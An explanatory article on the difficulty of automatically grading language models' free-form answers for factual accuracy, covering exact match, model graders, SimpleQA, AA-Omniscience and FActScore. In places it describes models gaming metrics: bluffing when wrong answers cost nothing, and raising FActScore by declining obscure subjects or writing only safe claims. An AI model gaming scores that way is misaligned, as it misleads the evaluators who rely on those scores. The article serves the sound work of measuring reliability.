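# Why free-form answers from language models are hard to grade automatically for factual accuracy

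## What grading a factual answer involves

A large language model is a program that has learned the patterns of an enormous body of text and writes new text in reply to a question or an instruction. Many people now use these models to look things up. A false answer can be as fluent as a true one, so anyone who wants to know how far to rely on a model has to grade its answers by deciding whether each one is true. A person with a search engine can grade a few hundred answers. Developers need to grade many thousands, and to do it again with each new version, so they give most of the work to an automatic grader, which today is usually a second language model with written instructions.

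### True, supported, faithful

A model's false statements are commonly called hallucinations, but the meaning of the term has drifted. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In research on summarization, it came to cover anything the original document did not support, even if it was correct. For chatbots, it mostly means a fluent statement that is false about the world, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a plausible falsehood. A definition that covers all these uses is content that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it must follow.

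An answer can be true but unfaithful to a document, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. The user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage, so a grader would mark it right in a test of general knowledge but wrong in a test of summarization.

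A grader can check a claim only against a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia or the open web, not against the truth itself. It counts the claim as supported when the source confirms it, but the source may be out of date, wrong or missing the relevant fact. Liu and colleagues therefore label claims true, false or unknown, using "unknown" when the chosen reference cannot settle the claim. Many graders have only two labels, supported and unsupported, so they give an obscure but true claim that the source omits the same label as a false one.

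*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the prompt, and treats factual accuracy as a separate problem. In its example, a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo. By late 2024 the right answer was Paris, so the reply is false, but it is consistent with the training data and therefore not a hallucination under this definition. The distinction helps a developer work out what to repair, but a grader can make little use of it, because the relevant text could be anywhere in the training data, and under the wide definition above the Tokyo answer is a failure.

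### From multiple choice to open answers

How hard grading is depends first on the question. With multiple choice, the grader only compares one letter with another and cannot go wrong, but the score is hard to interpret because a model can evidently recognize a right answer that it could not have produced. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

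A short question with a gold answer, meaning the answer or list of answers that the benchmark's authors recorded as correct, gives no options to choose from. The grader has to decide whether the reply means the same as the gold answer, which can be worded in many ways. Recent language models do this well. Chandak and colleagues measured how closely graders agreed with a rule-based check on hard problems from a mathematics benchmark, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 0.97 when it had the gold answer. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the gold answer but only 0.72 without it, well below the much smaller model that had the answer.

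Grading against a gold answer requires questions that have exactly one correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions written to meet this requirement. Writers had to ask, for example, "which city" rather than "where", and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. Wei and colleagues still estimate that about 3% of the items are faulty. For one item, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

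An open-ended request, such as "Tell me about the Eiffel Tower", has no gold answer. The reply may contain dozens of statements, any of which may be false. Nobody could list these statements in advance, so the grader has to check whatever the model writes.

A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. SimpleQA has a separate grade for this, "not attempted", but most benchmarks do not. Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards bluffing, because if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess can only help. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining 0 and an error minus 9, a model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points from answering, so answering beats abstaining only if *p* exceeds 0.9. The grade may also depend on how the model expresses doubt. The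 annotators in *HalluScore* (2026) recorded a wrong answer as an error rather than a hallucination if the model had expressed uncertainty about it.

### One reply, taken apart

Suppose the question is "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?" and the gold answer is 1889. A model replies: "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. Gustave Eiffel designed it, and it was the tallest structure in the world until the Empire State Building overtook it."

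The date is right. The designer is debatable. Maurice Koechlin and Émile Nouguier, two engineers at Eiffel's company, conceived the tower, the architect Stephen Sauvestre reworked its appearance, and Eiffel bought the rights to the engineers' patent. The last statement is false because the Chrysler Building took the record in 1930.

A grader that looks for the gold answer finds 1889 and passes the reply. The grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), written for a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, would also pass it, because they count only the direct answer and ignore extra information unless it contradicts the gold answer. Haas and colleagues chose this rule because, when they ran the older instructions ten times on each reply, the grader kept changing its verdict on some replies, including correct answers with additional information.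 The SimpleQA instructions in *Cortex* (2026) instead fail any reply that "adds a false claim". That rule should fail this reply for its claim about the Empire State Building, but the grader receives only the question, the gold answer and the candidate answer, so it would have to know already what really overtook the tower. Two graders can therefore give the same reply opposite marks while each follows its own instructions.

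To grade everything the reply asserts, a grader has to split the text into claims, make each claim self-contained, find evidence, judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and combine the verdicts. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes most existing graders of long answers as versions of this procedure, including FActScore, which scores biographies claim by claim. FacTool, which checks claims with search engines, code and databases, works in much the same way.

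Decomposition splits the reply into short statements that each carry one piece of information. Here there are four: the tower was completed in 1889, Gustave Eiffel designed it, it was the tallest structure in the world, and the Empire State Building overtook it. If two claims stay joined, evidence for the true one can lead a grader to accept the false one as well. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring pattern. Splitting errors need not be a large problem, however. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a grader for veterinary answers, reports a manual review of 120 decompositions that found faults in 11, most often a slight shift of meaning. Correcting them hardly changed the final scores.

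A claim is self-contained when a reader can understand and check it without the text it came from. Rewriting a claim this way means replacing pronouns with names, such as "it" with "the Eiffel Tower", and keeping every detail that affects whether the claim is true. For example, "The Empire State Building overtook the Eiffel Tower as the tallest structure in the world" is false. If a grader drops "as the tallest structure in the world", it will pass the claim, because the Empire State Building is taller and the remaining words are true if they refer to height alone. Not every sentence makes a claim that should be graded, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypothetical cases as checkable facts can penalise a model unfairly.

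Next the grader searches its knowledge source, where it may retrieve the wrong passage. A page describing the Empire State Building as the tallest building of its day would look like confirmation, even though the sentence about the Chrysler Building is on a page the search never opened. Later steps cannot correct this error because, as *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes, a verifier can keep or reject the passages it receives but cannot add one that was never selected.

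To judge support, a grader compares the claim with the evidence. It can go wrong by reading more into a passage than the passage contains, or by relying on a passage that is incomplete. Both errors are easy to make with the claim about the designer, because some reference texts call Gustave Eiffel the designer outright and others name Koechlin and Nouguier. A grader that has found only one of these texts has no indication that the other exists, so its verdict will depend on which one it found.

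The last step is to combine the four verdicts into one. Two claims are clearly supported, so the reply's factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported, is 2/4, or 3/4 if the grader accepts Eiffel as the designer. If a single false claim fails the whole reply, it fails either way. Kalai and colleagues use that strict rule in their theory but remark that counting the errors would be more natural for a text such as a biography. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) points out that mistakes from the earlier steps also carry over into this one. They add up over a long answer, so a grader's accuracy on whole answers differs from its accuracy on single claims. A grader that labels 95% of single claims correctly, with independent errors, gets all ten labels right in only about 60% of ten-claim answers (0.95 to the tenth power).

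None of the five steps would detect a fact that the reply left out. Factual recall, the share of required facts that an answer includes, does measure omissions, but someone has to decide beforehand which facts are required. That is trivial for a question about the tower's date but a matter of judgement for "Tell me about the Eiffel Tower".

### Scoring the grader

To find out how good a grader is, researchers compare its labels with those of human annotators, who may be ordinary crowd workers, trained fact-checkers or specialists in the subject (verdicts from the last two are expert labels). Take 100 claims. The annotators find 80 supported and 20 unsupported, and the grader's labels fall like this:

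| | Annotators: supported | Annotators: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: supported | 77 | 8 | 85 |
| Grader: unsupported | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of labels on which the two agree, here (77 + 12)/100, or 89%. If "supported" is the positive label, the 8 unsupported claims the grader passed are false positives and the 3 supported claims it failed are false negatives. The grader's precision is the share of its positive labels that are right, 77/85 or 0.91. Its recall is the share of real positives it found, 77/80 or 0.96. F1, here 0.93, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

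Those figures overstate how well the grader does its main job, which is to catch unsupported claims. If "unsupported" is the positive label, precision falls to 12/15 (0.80), recall to 12/20 (0.60) and F1 to 0.69. Papers differ in which label they treat as positive, so an F1 reported without that information can mislead. Zheng and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging the F1 of the two labels (macro-F1, 0.81 in this example). They also report the share of unsupported claims that a grader wrongly accepts, which is 8 of 20 here. That share can be much higher in practice. On FaStFact-Bench, a human-annotated set of long answers, the small open model Qwen3-8B accepted 90% of the unsupported claims when it worked without search. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, accepted 42%, and the grader that Zheng and colleagues trained to search the web still accepted 36%.

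Accuracy has a related weakness. A useless grader that labels everything "supported" would score 80% on the 100 claims above. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators label 80% of the claims "supported" and the grader labels 85% that way, so by chance they would agree on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71 of the claims. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.62, and for the useless grader it is 0. Kappa also depends on the mix of claims, so kappas from different test sets are hard to compare. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, for example, 89% accuracy would give a kappa of about 0.78.

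Human annotators do not agree perfectly either, even when they have a gold answer to compare against. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators graded 1,994 model answers this way, and the average kappa between two of them was 0.80. Several language models did about as well. *Judge's Verdict* also explains that correlation, another common measure, is no substitute for kappa, because a grader that marks every answer somewhat too low can correlate almost perfectly with the annotators and seldom give the same mark.

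A grader's precision is the share of the claims it passed that the annotators also passed (77/85 in the table), while an answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are accurate. If the 100 claims came from one very long answer, its factual precision would be 80% by the annotators' count and 85% by the grader's. The grader made 11 mistakes, but the score is off by only 5 points because the 3 claims it wrongly failed offset 3 of the 8 it wrongly passed. If it had made 8 mistakes in each direction, the score would have been exactly right even though 16 labels were wrong.

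## Natural Questions: checking answers against a list of accepted ones

Natural Questions is a set of questions that people typed into Google's search engine. Google released it in 2019 with answers that annotators had found in Wikipedia, and researchers soon used it to test systems that must find or recall the answer on their own. This open version has 3,610 test questions, each with a short list of accepted answers. For years, researchers graded systems with a few lines of code that checked each response against that list.

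### Exact match and token F1

Exact match first puts the model's answer and the gold answers in lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then counts the model's answer as right if it is identical to any gold answer on the list, and as wrong otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit by counting the words an answer shares with the gold answer, regardless of their order. Precision here is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is again their harmonic mean. When the list has several gold answers, the answer is compared with each one and receives the highest score.

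Both measures suited systems that had learned from the benchmark's training examples to reply with a bare name or date, but chat models reply in sentences. Suppose the question is when the United States added the 50th star to its flag, and the gold answer is "July 4, 1960". A model replies, "America added the 50th star to its flag on July 4, 1960." This reply fails exact match. After normalization it has eleven words, three of which are in the gold answer, so its precision is 0.27, its recall is 1 and its token F1 is 0.43. The incorrect reply "July 4, 1959", the date of the 49th star, shares two of its three words with the gold answer and gets a higher F1 of 0.67.

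### Twelve systems graded again by hand

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) measured how much this distorted published scores. They drew 301 of the questions at random and collected 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs from 12 systems. Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia before answering. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and answered from memory. One version was given only the question, while the other was first given 64 sample questions with their short answers.

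Two annotators judged every question-answer pair. They could use a search engine but did not see the gold list or the system's name. Three automatic graders judged the same answers: BEM, a small classifier trained on human judgments of whether two answers are equivalent, and the language models InstructGPT and GPT-4. Each grader received the question, the gold answer and the candidate answer. For four of the systems, the table gives the percentage of the 301 questions answered correctly according to each method.

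| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as grader | GPT-4 as grader | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR² (best by exact match) | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR (lowest by human judgment) | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |

InstructGPT without examples scored far lower on exact match than the other 11 systems, but the annotators accepted 71.4% of its answers, and InstructGPT itself, used as a grader, accepted 77.1%. Giving it the 64 examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but raised the share of answers the annotators accepted by only 4 points, so most of the apparent gain came from learning the expected format. Exact match also ranked the 12 systems very differently from the annotators. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's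 tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.23, compared with 0.70 for BEM, 0.75 for InstructGPT and 0.79 for GPT-4.

Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 pairs that the annotators accepted and exact match rejected. In 50.3% of them, the answer reworded a gold answer, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", or put it in a full sentence. Another 20.6% were answers to questions with many possible answers, some of which were missing from the list. One question asked for an example of a government monopoly, for instance, and the list left out the US Postal Service. In 15.0%, the answer was more or less specific than the gold answer ("1960" for "July 4, 1960"). In about 14%, the question was ambiguous or the gold answer was wrong. For example, the list gave "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, when the right answer was "Mestizos". A few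 answers differed from the gold answer only in how they expressed a number.

Many of these differences are superficial enough for a search pattern to catch. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 444 older questions whose gold answers were written as such patterns. Grading seven systems this way gave almost the same ranking as the annotators did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The scores were still about 10 points too low on average.

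Patterns cannot help with a question such as "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", for which the only gold answer is "Peking". One system answered "Jicheng", an ancient name for the city, which is also correct. The two names look nothing alike, so accepting "Jicheng" requires some information about Chinese history, which a large language model may have. The model graders recovered most of the 493 missed answers, though BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. They did little better than exact match when the gold answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous.

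### Long answers that graders wrongly accept

Exact match makes one kind of mistake almost exclusively, which is to reject correct answers. The model graders also accepted wrong ones. The annotators had rejected 86 answers from InstructGPT without examples, and 47 of these contained unattributable material, meaning statements that no source backed up. InstructGPT as a grader accepted 30 of the 47, BEM 18 and GPT-4 9. One such answer, to the question who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, describes Jack Nicholson's win in convincing detail, but he received the award in 1976. (The film was from 1975, so a lenient reader might let this one pass.)

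These errors changed which version of InstructGPT scored higher. The annotators scored the version with 64 examples about 4 points above the version without examples. BEM scored the version without examples 4 points higher, InstructGPT scored it 9 points higher, and GPT-4 scored the two equally. The accepted fabrications are enough to explain the reversal. As a grader, InstructGPT passed 232 of the 301 answers from the version without examples. If it had rejected the 30 unattributable ones, that version would have scored 67.1%, just below the other's 67.8%. The same subtraction restores the annotators' ranking for BEM and GPT-4.

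The human ranking is not very reliable either. A gap of 4.4 points on 301 questions is 13 answers. The two annotators, who were authors of the paper, disagreed on 202 of the 1,490 pairs (13.6%), and a third annotator settled the disagreements. Most of the disputed questions were ambiguous ("what is the corporate tax rate in great britain"), called for a list ("who dies in the lost city of z") or had answers that change with time ("latest series of keeping up with the kardashians"). The annotators were not told which system had written each answer, although InstructGPT's full sentences must often have revealed it.

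*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested graders on a much larger set called EVOUNA. It contains five systems' answers to about 3,000 questions from Natural Questions and 1,900 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and people labelled each answer. FiD, a system that searches Wikipedia, answered in a few words, while Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot with web search, wrote long replies with background and sources. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answers on which each grader agreed with the human label.

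| Grader | FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 89.7 | 84.8 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.6 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 69.5 |
| A second human | 96.3 | 96.8 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

For the four chat systems, string matching meant looking for an accepted answer anywhere in the reply. This crude search beat GPT-3.5 by 13 points at grading Bing Chat's answers. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its agreement on Bing Chat's answers from 69.5% to 80.4% but lowered it on FiD's from 93.6% to 90.2%. Asking it to explain its verdict lowered the Bing Chat figure to 55.6%.

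Both teams used the same OpenAI model as a grader (text-davinci-003, which one team called InstructGPT and the other GPT-3.5), but it erred in opposite directions. Kamalloo and colleagues found that it accepted too many long answers, while in EVOUNA its errors were mostly rejections of answers that people had accepted. The instructions may explain part of this difference. Wang and colleagues instructed the model to judge by the gold answers, while Kamalloo and colleagues asked only whether the candidate was correct. Even when instructed to use the gold answers, the model sometimes accepted answers that didn't match them, such as Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal when the gold answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

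The second human scored consistently at 95% or more partly because the task was easier. Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time, then did the labelling themselves by comparing answers with the gold list. They kept gold answers that contained factual errors and judged by those too. One question asks where the greasers, a gang in the novel *The Outsiders*, live. The gold answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma", so the label for "the East Side of town" is "incorrect", although the greasers do live there. An EVOUNA label therefore records whether an answer matches the list, and two people can agree on that more easily than on whether the answer is true.

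### Correct answers that the list omits

*Judge's Verdict* found that some language models apply a list of accepted answers about as reliably as people do. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with a human annotator's on 50 answers from each of five models for every type of question. The two agreed on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer and on 99.3% where any one of several answers was acceptable. They agreed on every answer to deliberately ambiguous questions, but for those GPT-5 only had to identify whether the model had asked for clarification or committed to an answer.

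Such agreement does not show that the list is right. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, drew 998 answers from EVOUNA, half labelled "correct" and half "incorrect". Two annotators checked 400 of these against the facts without seeing the gold list. From these checks, Feng, Zhang and Chen estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks incorrect are correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct are wrong. Some gold answers had gone out of date. For the largest city in Ohio, the list has Cleveland and several misspellings of it, so the correct answer, "Columbus", is marked incorrect. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, cite research that found outdated gold answers in 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive items in popular factual benchmarks.

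The table compares several graders' judgments with the new labels. The last two rows use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a recent language model, as the judge.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Gold answer anywhere in the reply | 6% | 28% |
| BEM | 40% | 15% |
| DeepSeek with the gold list | 3% | 20% |
| FactForm | 7% | 8% |

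Feng and colleagues propose FactForm, a method that accepts an answer matching the gold list unless the answer also contains a false statement about the specific thing asked. If there is no match, it checks the answer against a short factual note that DeepSeek has written from Wikipedia passages. The search for these passages uses only the question, so a wrong answer cannot lead the grader to passages that seem to confirm it. If the note is not enough to decide, the model uses its own knowledge.

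The note can also lead FactForm to accept a wrong answer. In one case, the note listed a gale as forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort wind scale, and FactForm accepted "9" although the gold answer was "8" and the annotators agreed with the gold answer. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the judge given only the list was more accurate than FactForm. FactForm's advantage over such judges also depended on the model. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek, FactForm made no fewer errors than they did.

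Besides distorting accuracy scores, one-sided grading errors can mislead developers who use graded answers to adjust a model's confidence estimates. This matters when a system shows an answer only if its confidence passes a threshold. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues found that exact match marked 42% of the correct ones wrong. The adjustments that looked best under those grades made the system far too cautious. At a threshold of 0.8, it showed 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than with the unadjusted estimates and held back only 8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller, and could have been due to chance.

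### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

SimpleQA asks questions that have a single answer, which avoids many of the gaps in a list of accepted answers. It grades a reply as incorrect if any part contradicts the gold answer, even tentatively. A reply with no contradiction is correct if it contains the whole gold answer and not attempted otherwise. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, so "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is graded as incorrect, and advice to look it up online is graded as not attempted.

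Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. In another check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader, a version of ChatGPT, failed 56 of the answers, 15 of which were correct. The grader had wrongly failed under 2% of the correct answers, but because nearly all the answers were correct, these mistakes made up more than a quarter of the failures.

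With three grades there are several ways to compute a score. SimpleQA uses the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. If *C* answers are correct, *A* attempted and *N* is the number of questions, this works out as

F = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*)

A guess that is right with probability *p* adds 2*p* to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score F on average whenever *p* exceeds F/2. A model that scores 0.40 gains from any guess with a better than 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their score can reward guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative, similar to the one Kalai and colleagues later proposed.

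Two models can also get nearly the same score while behaving very differently. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues measured scores of 28.3 and 28.2 for the 2025 models Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4 attempted about a third of the questions and got 16% of all questions wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted nearly all of them and got 69% wrong.

Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats numbers in this cleaned-up version. The old instructions required an answer to match the gold answer to its last significant figure. A model that put the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,333 was therefore marked wrong, because the gold answer was 8,282. The new gold answer includes an acceptable range, from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4.

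The cleaning revealed more doubtful gold answers than the 3% Wei and colleagues had estimated for SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues dropped 145 (12%) of the 1,218 questions left after the earlier filters because they were ambiguous or sources disagreed. The earlier filters probably account for some of the difference. When questions overlapped, those filters favoured the ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and a question with a faulty gold answer is likely to be among them.

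It is also hard to decide which replies count as "not attempted". *KoSimpleQA* (2025), which describes a Korean counterpart of the benchmark, reports that the SimpleQA grader put false refusals, irrelevant replies and garbled text in this category when they should have counted as incorrect. Each misclassified reply makes *A* smaller and so inflates the model's F.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon leads *AA-Omniscience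 v1.1* with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and gave no definite answer to about 10%. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1's rate is roughly 70% (22 out of 32) despite its high accuracy, because knowing a lot does not by itself lower the rate. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a rate that low by declining almost every question.

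News reports can easily misstate what a hallucination rate measures. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes the model as hallucinating at that rate on factual questions. If the 4.2% figure is right, an index of 54 implies that the model answered about 56% of the questions correctly and only about 2% incorrectly.

### Answers with several items

Many questions have a set of correct answers, and a reply can get some of them right, miss others and invent a few. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran collected 9,045 such questions, with gold lists of three to ten items from Wikipedia tables. When a language model judged a whole list at once, its verdicts agreed poorly with those of human graders, because language models tend to accept a list in which most items look plausible. Their method therefore grades each item separately. A program splits the reply and the gold list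 into items and pairs them one to one to maximize total word overlap. A language model then decides whether the two items in each pair match. Any unpaired item counts as wrong.

One question asks which Bruno Mars songs earned him nominations for an MTV choreography award as both performer and choreographer between 2010 and 2024. The gold list has three songs: "The Lazy Song", "Treasure" and "Finesse (Remix)". Suppose a model names "Treasure", "Finesse" and two songs that are not on the list. If the judge accepts "Finesse" as a match for "Finesse (Remix)", two of the model's four songs are right (a precision of 0.50) and two of the three gold songs are present (a recall of 0.67), so F1 is 0.57.

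Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked the method against human grades for 3,313 items in 571 replies. The correlation between automatic and human F1 scores was 0.965, and the automatic scores were slightly lower overall. Word overlap paired the right items 99.7% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from a judge with 4 billion parameters differed by an average of 0.022 from those of the standard judge, which has 120 billion.

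The gold lists also had few errors. An audit found errors in 8 of 481 (1.7%), mostly because the question was ambiguous. But the auditors compared each list with the Wikipedia table it came from. If the table leaves out a song, the grader will mark a model wrong for naming it, and the auditors would not have counted the omission as an error.

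## FActScore: scoring biographies claim by claim

A biography has no single correct version, so *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks each claim the model wrote against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

FActScore grades individual claims rather than whole sentences because a single sentence often contains both supported and unsupported claims. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 claims per sentence, and 40% of the sentences were mixed in this way. If annotators graded whole sentences, they would have to argue over what "partly supported" means. Failing every mixed sentence would avoid that problem, but a biography with one unsupported claim per sentence would then get the same zero as one that is almost entirely invented.

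### The definition

For a single biography *y*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (1 / |*A*(*y*)|) × Σ I[*a* is supported by *C*]

Here *A*(*y*) is the list of claims in the biography, |*A*(*y*)| is the number of claims on that list, and *C* is the knowledge source. The sum runs over every claim *a* on the list. The indicator I[…] equals 1 if *C* supports the claim and 0 otherwise, so *f*(*y*) is the biography's factual precision. The score of a model *M* is

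FActScore(*M*) = E[*f*(*M*(*x*)) | *M*(*x*) responds]

where *x* is a prompt, *M*(*x*) is the model's reply and E stands for the average over prompts. The condition after the bar leaves out every prompt that the model declines to answer.

FActScore counts each biography equally, regardless of length. Suppose a model writes one biography with 10 claims, all supported, and another with 40 claims, half of them supported. The model's FActScore is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%, although Wikipedia supports only 30 of the 50 claims, or 60%.

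A model can also raise its score by declining to write about obscure people, or by writing only a few safe claims. The formula doesn't account for missing facts, which a later method, SAFE, tries to measure. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score. By default, their released software also lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims.

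The definition depends on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia because it covers people well and is fairly consistent. They concede that the method does not suit debatable subjects or sources that often conflict. Equal weight is hard to defend even for biographies, because inventing a criminal conviction lowers the score no more than getting a middle name wrong.

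### Eight claims from one sentence

An appendix to the paper splits a sentence from a biography of the singer and actress Ylona Garcia into eight claims. The sentence says she has appeared in three television programmes: *ASAP* (with the full name in brackets), *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. The table paraphrases the claims and gives the label that Min and colleagues assigned to each.

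| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
| One of them is *ASAP* | Supported |
| The name *ASAP* is short for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
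| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

"Not supported" covers claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims for which it has no evidence. The "irrelevant" claims in this sentence elaborate on an appearance that Wikipedia does not confirm, so it no longer matters whether they are true. Claims are also irrelevant when they are about the wrong subject. In one biography of a man called John Estes, this applies to all four claims in a sentence about William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*.

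Four of the eight claims in the sentence about Garcia are supported, so it scores 50%. Leaving out the irrelevant claims would raise that to 67%. Two of the supported claims are about *ASAP* rather than Garcia, and critics have since built whole biographies out of claims like these, which are easy to get right.

### The human study

Min and colleagues had people compute the score by hand before automating it. They chose 183 subjects from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, spread evenly across four world regions and five levels of fame. They measured fame by a person's mentions in Wikipedia or the page views of their article, whichever was higher. This number ranged from under 100 for the "very rare" group to over 100,000 for the "very frequent" group. Three systems wrote the biographies: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers.

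InstructGPT first split each text into claims. Annotators then corrected the result, dividing claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test labelled the claims, with two people independently labelling a tenth of the material. The work cost about $4 per biography. For each system in the table, the four columns from "supported" to "declined to answer" add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

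| System | Claims per biography | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5 | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3 | 90% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5 | 88% |

The FActScore column can be calculated from the others. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts, and 50.0 divided by 0.858 gives its FActScore of 58.3. This calculation keeps irrelevant claims in the denominator, so they lower a model's score as much as false ones do. Without them, the scores would be roughly 49 for InstructGPT, 65 for ChatGPT and 85 for PerplexityAI, which would gain the most. A quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained sentences unrelated to the person, apparently because it copied search results wholesale.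 If each refusal counted as a zero, ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would shrink from 15.8 points to 7.7.

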